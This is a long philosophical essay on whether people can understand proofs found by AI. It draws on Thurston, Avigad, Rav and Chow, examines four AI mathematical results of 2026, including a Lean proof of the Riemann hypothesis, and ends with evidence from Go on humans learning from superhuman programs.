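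Steiner and Avigad would agree about all these cases, but Steiner's test applies to the proof and Avigad's to the reader. The student who could reproduce the proof about √2 but not adapt it to √3 didn't understand it, even though other people adapt it easily. An AI could therefore publish only explanatory proofs and still leave its readers without understanding. Avigad also points out that mathematicians praise proofs for simplicity, generality and depth, and that explanation may not account for all of these.

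Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but she rejects the conclusion many philosophers draw from this, that understanding is a kind of know-how, like knowing how to swim. She thinks the inference conflates different kinds of ability. The dispute hardly affects how to judge whether someone understands a proof, since both sides would ask the person to explain it and use it.

In his account of understanding, Avigad deliberately ignores how the abilities come about, whether in a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. An AI that can adapt and extend its proofs therefore understands them in his sense. Anyone who thinks people should understand mathematics too has to explain why the AI's understanding isn't enough.

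### What being told leaves out

Suppose a friend who knows the domino puzzle tells you that no covering exists, and you believe him. You know the answer. If he adds "because of the colors", you also know something about the reason. But unless you can work out what the colors have to do with it, you will be no better prepared for the strips of three.

The philosopher Alison Hills has made this point about ethics. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarizes her view that someone who understands a moral matter can explain it, follow other people's explanations of it and reach conclusions for herself. You can learn that eating meat is wrong by taking someone's word for it, but that doesn't make you able to explain why or to judge the next case. Hills concludes that people who want moral understanding should not rely on what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony.

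The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that this conclusion goes too far. It grants that testimony gives only knowledge, but denies that people would understand any more by ignoring reliable testimony. In mathematics, too, deferring to others about whether a theorem is true can be a good first step towards understanding it. For example, someone who knows that no covering exists can stop hunting for one and start looking for the obstacle.

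*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can produce understanding itself when the listener's existing beliefs and knowledge contribute significantly to it. "Look at the colors" is only a hint, but many people who hear it can finish the argument. A good explanation relies on what the listener already knows in much the same way, so its success depends on who hears it. The hint would be useless to a child who had never noticed that the colors on a chessboard alternate.

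### Thurston's two fields

The best-known defense of understanding as the aim of mathematics began as a reply to criticism. In the early 1990s, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wanted mathematicians to separate speculation more clearly from proof, and used some of Thurston's work as an example of the problem. Thurston answered in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that they were measuring the wrong thing. He judged success by whether *people* (his emphasis) think more clearly, not by a quota of theorems. He compared pursuing a quota to the mistake of a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds he has no use for the printout.

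His larger example is the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that if any map needed five colors, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand particular patterns of countries. They then used a computer to show, pattern by pattern, that an even smaller map would also need five colors. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colors.

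Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and came from "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Later events support him. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole argument, which dealt with the doubts but made it no easier to see why four colors are enough. People do understand some of the proof. The overall plan fits in a paragraph, and mathematicians still use discharging, the method that produced the list of patterns, on other problems. But nobody can hold the cases in mind and see a common reason why they all work out.

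Thurston also describes what happened to two fields he worked in. The first was the theory of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a closed book. As a young man, he proved dramatic theorems about foliations faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he believed plenty of good questions remained.

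He gives two explanations. First, his papers were daunting. They relied on background that few readers had, and they contained remarks, such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", that mystified most readers. Second, he had assumed that others wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to get credit for their own theorems.

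Thurston behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. But he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, some of whom reported that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he found he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. With other parts it was the reverse. He was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove, which left room for others, and the field thrived. He concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. When Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture about a decade after the essay, he used a different method,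 as Thurston had expected someone would.

Thurston's story is persuasive, but it is his own account of his career. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work, including a proof he never published in full. Jaffe and Quinn praised his answer in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, but complained that he had avoided their main concern, honesty in print about what had and had not been proved. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor warn in *As Thurston Says* that mathematicians disagree about what they are doing, so no single mathematician is a reliable guide to the whole practice.

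The story is also hard to use as an argument for better explanation, because Thurston changed two things between the fields. He explained more, and he left more theorems for other people to prove, so we can't tell from his account which mattered more. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) concludes from the foliations episode that mathematicians choose problems partly on the assurance of a "contact of minds" with an audience. If people left foliations mainly because they saw no credit to be won, an AI that proves everything within reach could drive mathematicians out of a field however well it explains the results. The AI could hold theorems back, as Thurston did, but only until somebody asked for them.

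### An oracle and an unsolved problem of explanation

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a forerunner of Riehl's all-knowing oracle. Enayat (2026) retells the story in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. A mathematician types in any properly stated problem, and the machine immediately answers "true" or "false". Rav knew that logic rules out such a machine. But if people wanted proofs only to find out what is true, then with such a machine they could stop proving things and spend their time thinking up conjectures.

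Rav thought this would be a disaster, because he believed that mathematical knowledge is mainly in proofs. A theorem is a summary, while its proof contains the methods, constructions and connections that people use in other problems.

A patient user of the oracle could still learn something from its verdicts. If you asked it about every way of cutting two squares out of a chessboard, you would soon notice that the answer is "true" exactly when the squares have different colors, and that could easily lead you to the coloring argument. But this works when the pattern is simple and someone thinks to look at the colors. For most research problems, nobody would know what to look at.

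Enayat points out that Rav's machine, which gives only verdicts, now seems modest because AI also supplies proofs. He still expects a great many correct but esoteric proofs, with understanding lagging far behind. Anyone who tries to read the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis already gets little more from it than a verdict.

Proofs that people cannot follow also come in much smaller sizes. A group is a set with a kind of multiplication in which every element has an inverse, such as the symmetries of a shape, and textbooks usually define it with three or four axioms. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, describes how a program called OTTER showed that a single equation is enough:

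$$x \cdot (y \cdot (((z \cdot z^{-1}) \cdot (u \cdot y)^{-1}) \cdot x))^{-1} = u.$$

The proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and invites readers to work out how to get from each line to the next, which is very hard. Dividing the steps into smaller ones that a person could check makes the proof unmanageably long.

Mathematics written by people can be poorly explained too. In *A beginner's guide to forcing*, Chow (2007) proposes that mathematicians recognize open exposition problems alongside the familiar open research problems. Solving one means explaining a subject so clearly that every step seems motivated and students feel they could have found the results themselves. His example is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen introduced in 1963.

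Cohen used forcing on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. He wanted to show that the hypothesis does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory, which meant building a structure, called a model, in which the axioms hold and the hypothesis fails. Chow explains how one might start with a countable model, whose members an outsider could list as first, second, third and so on. There are too many sets of whole numbers to list, so a countable model must lack most of them. One can then try to add enough of the missing sets to make the hypothesis false, much as algebraists add a new number, such as i, to a number system.

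Careless additions would break the axioms, so Cohen built the new set one step at a time and tracked which properties each step would "force" the enlarged model to have.

More than forty years later, many textbooks contained complete and correct proofs of all this, but Chow reported that forcing was still "totally mysterious to the vast majority of mathematicians". Readers could verify the theorems and even use forcing as a black box to prove new results, yet they still felt that only a genius could have found it. Chow didn't claim to have solved this problem, only to have written a guide for beginners.

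Chow's readers could check and apply the theorems without seeing how anyone would think of them, so they had some of the abilities Avigad describes but not others. Forcing also shows that good explanations do not appear automatically once a result is famous and its proof is public. Experts had written textbooks on it for decades without producing an explanation that satisfied Chow, and AI is adding new results much faster than Cohen's generation did.

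### Would a better AI do just as well?

Most of the reasons people give for wanting to understand mathematics are practical: understanding leads to new ideas, prevents mistakes in using a theorem, and lets people check that an AI proved the right thing. One can object that a good enough AI would provide each of these benefits without human understanding.

The reason Rav and Thurston stress most for understanding proofs is that it leads to new ideas. Venkatesh gives an example of how the way people understand a subject affects which ideas they think of. Pure mathematicians and numerical analysts both know that a matrix A, which is a grid of numbers, can be written as a product QR of two simpler matrices. Numerical analysts found that if you multiply the two in the opposite order, factor the result and repeat, the matrix usually settles into a form with important numbers called its eigenvalues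 on the diagonal. Pure mathematicians knew the same factorization as a fact about choosing perpendicular axes. The repetition makes little sense in those terms, so it was hard for them even to think of the method.

But an AI can also have ideas, and they may differ from ours. Venkatesh compares his solution of a competition problem about whole numbers a and b with one by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Number theorists often replace numbers by their remainders after division by a prime. This suits people because most school algebra, including division, still works on the remainders. Venkatesh did this and eventually found that he should look at primes that divide ab + 1. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1 itself, which is usually not prime, so dividing one remainder by another can fail. A trained person can translate between the two solutions but would be less likely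 to think of AlphaProof's.

If the aim is only to have more theorems, this reason for human understanding no longer holds once AI is better than people at having ideas, and the results of 2026 suggest that it is already weakening. Venkatesh and his coauthors once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He is fond of the theory, but says they would not have bothered if a machine could have told them the answer. Concepts save people effort, so people may stop developing them when machines do the work. He thinks mathematical language could change so completely that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand each other.

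Another reason to understand a proof is to avoid misusing the theorem. Someone who remembers only that a board needs equal numbers of black and white squares might conclude that equal numbers are enough, and overlook a stranded corner. Someone who understands the argument is less likely to make that error. An AI could check each board instead if it had an accurate description. A person who doesn't understand the theorem may not know which details to mention, but a good AI would ask, or look for itself. So this reason holds where people have to act on a theorem without an AI that can see the whole situation, and such cases will probably become rarer.

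Checking that an AI proved the right thing is harder to delegate to another AI. A second AI can compare a formal statement with what people meant, and may do this better than most people. But it can't settle on its own authority what they meant, or whether they still want it once they see the consequences. Venkatesh quotes Edward Huntington, a mathematician who worked on axioms in the early twentieth century. Huntington wrote that the axioms determine the answer to a question once you ask it, but they don't require you to ask it. He attributed the choice of questions, definitions and even axioms to "human volition".

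This reason holds for as long as mathematics is supposed to serve people's purposes, but it can require little understanding. With Fermat's last theorem, people need to understand only the statement, not the proof. With new concepts, such as Demski's definitions of trust, they need to understand much more, because people often learn whether a definition captures what they meant by seeing what they can prove from it, and why.

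Finally, many mathematicians value understanding for its own sake. Thurston writes of the "real joy" of learning ways of thinking that "explain and organize and simplify". An AI can't give you that joy by understanding the mathematics for you. It might give you an explanation that only seems to make sense, and with it the pleasant feeling of insight without the understanding, but on Avigad's account you could find that out by trying to use what you had learned.

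The serious objection is that understanding might be just as valuable in a machine. Avigad's definition leaves this open, and a person who cares only that deep understanding of prime numbers exists somewhere in the universe could be content for AI to have it. Thurston would have disagreed. In a 2010 post reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". Whether one agrees with him depends on what one values, and neither view can be refuted by building better AI.

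Those who side with Thurston still have to decide how much understanding is enough. He accepted that people sometimes need a theorem only "so that they can quote it and rely on it", and he didn't mind when they quoted his. Even before AI, nobody could understand all of mathematics. But if Venkatesh is right about how the language of mathematics may change, people cannot keep putting off understanding new results and expect to catch up, because later results will use concepts they never learned.

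## What people could learn from the AI proofs of 2026

After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and had a computer confirm that they were consistent, "not that I understood any of them" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). AI has broken the link between proving a theorem and understanding it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding.

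The argument's fourth premise is that AI results do not come with understanding. Four famous results from 2026 are a test of this premise. A student can check one with a short calculation, while another fills 17 million lines of code. All four are correct, so the only question here is what people could learn from them.

### Three counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and produce the same number of outputs using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Here is one with two variables:

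$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

You can undo this map with another polynomial map. The second output is y, and if you subtract its square from the first output, you get x back. The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map of this kind has a determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

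By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for three or more variables. The counterexample is a formula whose determinant is constant but which sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. You can check it without trusting the AI, or even Lean, by working out the determinant and putting in the two points.

The formula shows that the conjecture is false, but not how anyone would think of it. Tao took this up the same month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noting that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The formula therefore probably has some structure behind it that mathematicians could use elsewhere. If a blind search could easily have found it, it might have taught them only that the conjecture is false. Although this was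 the easiest of the four results to check, it still needed explaining, and the formula gave mathematicians something small and definite to explain.

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. A finer grid can give more. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so in a grid with spacing 1/√65, you move a distance of exactly 1 by going 8 steps across and 1 up, or 7 across and 4 up. Counting all the directions, each point now has 16 others at distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more neighbors, but the count rises extremely slowly as you add points. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does substantially better.

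An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May with an argument that mathematicians could read. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). To do that, they had to follow the argument, which running Lean doesn't require. Popular explanations soon followed. Sanderson recommended a video about the result by the mathematics channel Polylog in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which took place before OpenAI announced the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September. The video therefore appeared within four months of the disproof.

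The invariant subspace problem is harder to state. Rotating ordinary space about an axis moves most points, but it keeps the axis in place, as well as the plane through the center at right angles to the axis. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces because the rotation never takes a point out of them. Another operation acts on infinite lists of numbers, shifting every entry one place to the right and putting a 0 at the front. This operation keeps no line in place, but a list that begins with 0 still begins with 0 after the shift, so the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace.

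For decades, nobody knew whether every operation of this general kind has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the one containing only the zero list. (Technically, the problem concerns closed subspaces and bounded linear operators on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space.) On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

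This is also a counterexample, but you can't check it by putting in two points, because you have to rule out infinitely many subspaces. The paper's five pages therefore have to give a general reason why every subspace fails, and a specialist who follows them will learn that reason. The paper is only three days old, so it's too soon to know what people will do with it.

### Seventeen million lines

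The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1 - 3^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1 - 5^{-s}} \times \cdots$$

The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Together they produce every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. With all the primes, you get every whole number exactly once, which gives back the sum. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive site that Claude wrote at Casey Dunn's request, lets readers switch on the primes one by one and watch the whole numbers appear.

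Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s, and the places where it equals zero determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. For example, the standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has real part ½. This would keep the error in the estimate for primes below x to roughly √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. A zero with a larger real part would allow much larger errors.

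Alpöge released his proof on November 20 as 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note. The files also prove a more general version of the Riemann Hypothesis. On the same day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day, and added that two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They ended their statement by looking forward to the work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

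That work had hardly begun. A few days later, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

Alpöge had a prose version but decided not to release it. He called it an "unreadable travesty" and said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Many people believed that number, which he later explained was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end". Even 60,000 pages are far too many for anyone to read with care, so releasing the draft would have made little difference to what people understood.

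The four-page note was more useful because it described the idea behind the proof. In the passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

The method relies on multiplicity, which is the number of times a root is repeated. For example, 3 is a double root of (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, but if every root is repeated at least ten times, it has at most 10 different roots. So you can show that an equation has few solutions by finding a polynomial of fairly low degree that has a highly repeated root at every solution. You can detect repeated roots with calculus, because the polynomial's derivative is also zero there.

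This approach runs into trouble with ordinary whole numbers, where finding multiplicity corresponds to what Alpöge calls "something like differentiating whole numbers". Ideas from a simpler case led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would stand in for a little multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected the length of this chain to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

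This description of the proof is a hint, like "look at the colors" in the domino puzzle, but it is much harder to use. Number theorists know Stepanov's argument and many know theta lifts, but to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis they would have to reconstruct most of what is in the 17 million lines. Alpöge could not help them much yet, because by his own account he was not able to produce anything readable. According to his timeline, the work began with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ended on November 16, four days before the release.

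### Two weeks of reading

Mathematicians started breaking the proof into parts on the first weekend. Bartosz Naskręcki made an illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the proof into three steps and links each part of the argument to the Lean code.

The hard step is an estimate. Take certain sums over the primes, subtract the size you would expect them to have, and combine the results. The proof shows that these combinations stay below

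$$x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon},$$

where ε can be as small as you like, so that the ceiling is only slightly higher than √x. They stay below it at every point between some large number Y and Y^{3/2}, and you can find such stretches as far out as you want.

The next step uses the estimate to rule out zeros with real part greater than ½, because any such zero would push the sums above the ceiling somewhere in those stretches. The last step uses the fact that the zeta function's zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Since there are no zeros to the right of ½, there are none to the left, so they all lie on the line.

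Number theorists already understood the kind of reasoning in the second and third steps, so the reason the hypothesis is true is mostly in the estimate. The estimate needs the long chains of theta lifts and several other large theories. As with the four-color theorem, people could soon describe the plan of the proof but couldn't explain why its hardest part works.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to get further with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The page Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a 164-page guide dated November 21 and a 265-page version dated the next day. The guide is meant to explain the argument in the style of classical number theory, and it derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the smaller estimates from known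 theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Someone who masters all 265 pages will know why the Riemann hypothesis follows from those thirteen statements, but will still have to trust Lean that the statements are true.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted two editions of a much shorter Lean proof of exactly the same theorems. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's 17 million. The other, intended for people to read, has about 300,000, so the shortest proof isn't the easiest to learn from. Most of the original's length clearly had nothing to do with how deep the theorem is. The proof was that long because Alpöge and Claude published the first complete version they had.

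Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University then used Claude to draft a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust, according to McBurnett. Rubinstein added a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge on December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

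Within ten days of the release, the AI company Axiom had also extended the proof's method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean. Being able to extend a proof is normally one of the best signs that someone understands it. But much of the work after the release came from people working with AI, so Axiom's extension could reflect what AI systems can do with the method more than what any person has understood.

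Rav valued proofs for the methods that people could reuse. The Riemann proof has been reusable from the start, but people may not be able to reuse it yet.

### Why some proofs taught more than others

Set side by side, the four results show how much the fourth premise depends on the case.

| Result | What its authors released | How people checked it | Explanation by December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
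| Unit distance (May) | A readable argument | Nine outside mathematicians verified it | Mathematicians could follow it, and a popular video existed within four months |
| Jacobian (July) | An explicit counterexample | A short calculation | Tao wrote a digestion the same month |
| Riemann (November) | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | Several proof checkers accepted it within a day | Outlines, and accounts that take some steps on trust |
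| Invariant subspace (December) | A five-page paper | Company researchers and proof checkers confirmed it | Too early to tell |

Sanderson offers a way to think about the differences. Talking to Dwarkesh Patel months before Alpöge's proof, he imagined several forms that a solution to the Riemann hypothesis could take. One was a link between fields that nobody had connected. A famous hint of such a link came when Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula from his work on how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. Dyson recognized it from the study of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei. An AI trained on both subjects wouldn't need a chance conversation to find the resemblance.

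Another possibility was a new theory. Sanderson, who compares theories to mountains, points out that the proof of Fermat's last theorem needed two, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms. People had to develop both theories before anyone could ask the question that connected them. The solution might also have been a very long chain of steps in which no single idea was central.

A link between fields should be the easiest of these to learn from, because experts in each field already know one side of it. Once they see the connection, they can often work out the consequences themselves. The unit distance result may be an example. Patel, who describes himself as a total outsider, saw it as AI combining ideas that people already had.

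A new theory takes longer to appreciate, even when people create it. Sanderson's example is whether there is a formula for solving equations of degree five, like the quadratic formula for degree two. Joseph-Louis Lagrange realized that the answer had to do with symmetry, meaning what happens to an expression when you swap its variables. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula exists, and Évariste Galois developed the idea into what became group theory. The French Academy of Sciences rejected Galois's papers, which were hard to follow and incomplete. Mathematicians didn't agree on the value of Lagrange's insight until about a hundred years after he had it. If an AI invented a theory this unfamiliar, people might need decades to appreciate it, however clearly it was written.

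People can check every step of a long chain of reasoning and still have no overview. The Riemann proof looks like such a chain, with many links between fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the connections between its steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the whole analysis was automatic. It assigned steps to fields using the names of files and results, so the exact numbers mean little. But if they are even roughly right, few people could know enough to follow the whole proof, and experts will have to teach one another parts of it.

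Zador also notes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. That would help readers, who would have to learn a lot of existing theory but not an entirely new one. It's an early judgment, though. Four days after the release, Williams reported that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

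The Jacobian counterexample doesn't fit any of Sanderson's descriptions because he was speculating about the Riemann hypothesis, not classifying every possible result. A single map can refute a conjecture about all maps, while proving a statement about all the zeros of the zeta function takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases. Three of these four results are refutations, so they make AI look easier to learn from than four proofs would.

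The kind of result is only part of the explanation, because authors also choose what to publish and when. The unreadable Riemann proof and the five-page paper on invariant subspaces both came from work with Claude, and Anthropic's researchers released them within twelve days of each other. If Alpöge had waited five days, he could have released a proof less than one-fiftieth as long, with a guide to reading it, and after a year there might have been an ordinary paper. He couldn't have published a five-page proof in November, though, because nobody had one. More time would have made the proof easier to follow, but it probably would still have been difficult.

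An AI proof from October is about the same function. It proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the real parts of the function's zeros never exceed some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by October 19, and that one mathematician described the implications as "staggering". So people can understand a proof on this subject even when an AI found it.

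But Quanta presented that proof as an exception among recent AI results. Famous results attract skilled readers who will spend weeks on them without pay. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October will get much less attention, and some may get none. So the modest form of the premise is true. An AI result can come with understanding, but nobody can count on it. How opaque a result is depends on the kind of proof and on what its authors decided to publish, and we can't tell from four famous cases how often AI results are opaque.

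### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers would object to calling the Riemann release a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that proofs have historically been shareable and intelligible, meaning that mathematicians can understand them and pass on their ideas. They think proofs need these qualities to justify mathematical beliefs properly. With a proof, you don't have to rely on testimony, at least in principle, because you can check it yourself.

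The Riemann proof is shareable in the sense that anyone can check it. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others can repeat his checks. But these checks show that the theorem is true without explaining why. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

It would be confusing to define a proof as something that has to be intelligible. Sernau's version proves the same theorems as Alpöge's and is far easier to study, so we would have to say that the hypothesis became a little more proved on November 25. We would also have to say that it is proved for some number theorists but not for most other mathematicians. It's simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved it on November 20 and that people are still learning why it is true.

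Readable writing doesn't guarantee a correct proof either. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written 940 pages without AI, in a form that mathematicians know how to read and discuss. About ninety people, working with AI coding agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, as McBurnett recounts. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript might still contain good ideas, but unlike Alpöge's code, it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

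The word "empty" in their title also goes too far. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof immediately confirmed hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis. Nobody had to understand the proof for that to happen. But nearly every mathematician already believed the hypothesis, so confirming it changed few people's minds about prime numbers. People at least learn from a refutation that something they had conjectured is wrong. With the Riemann hypothesis, most of what there is to learn is in the proof, so it matters a lot that the proof is opaque.

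An introduction printed with the article claims more broadly that none of the AI proofs has given people insight and understanding. The unit distance and quasi-Riemann results are strong evidence against this, since outside experts worked through both.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of the Millennium Prize problems, takes a more careful position. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and accepts that computers have verified the proof, but says that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding will undoubtedly be arduous". It says the principles behind the institute's rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

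Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared their full confidence within a day, when almost nobody could have explained the argument. So if the Clay Mathematics Institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof, it can't infer that they do from their acceptance of the result. The institute's formal conditions do not mention understanding, either. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and the global mathematics community must generally accept it. The wait would give people time to explain the proof, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Even if a suitable paper came out this month, the institute could not consider it before December 2028.

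## Learning from a stronger player in chess and Go

The Clay rules leave at least two years for people to study the Riemann proof. That time is useful only if people can learn from a machine that is better than they are, which is the argument's fifth premise. Chess and Go are the best places to look for evidence, because programs have been stronger than every human player for years and databases record most of professionals' tournament moves.

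IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2006 commercial programs were as strong as any champion, according to ratings in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). Go took longer. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Programs are now far ahead. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, no person has passed 3,900 at Go, while AlphaGo's successor reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

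### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program called KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually made. The grade was

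$$100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move}).$$

If KataGo's move would give the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gave 52%, the grade was 97.

The average grade hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game at which the sequence of moves from the start was one that nobody in the database had played before, and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departed from earlier games at move 10 therefore scored 50. The scores jumped after AlphaGo, although they should fall over time because every game adds sequences that later players can no longer be the first to try.

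New moves also became almost as good as familiar ones. Before AlphaGo, a new move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which left new moves only about 0.09 points worse.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar improvement, using 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before a strong program became freely available, the average professional move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 percentage points, or 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones. Professional tournaments ban the use of programs during games, so the players made these better moves unaided,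 which is augmentation in the strict sense.

### Did they understand the moves or memorize them?

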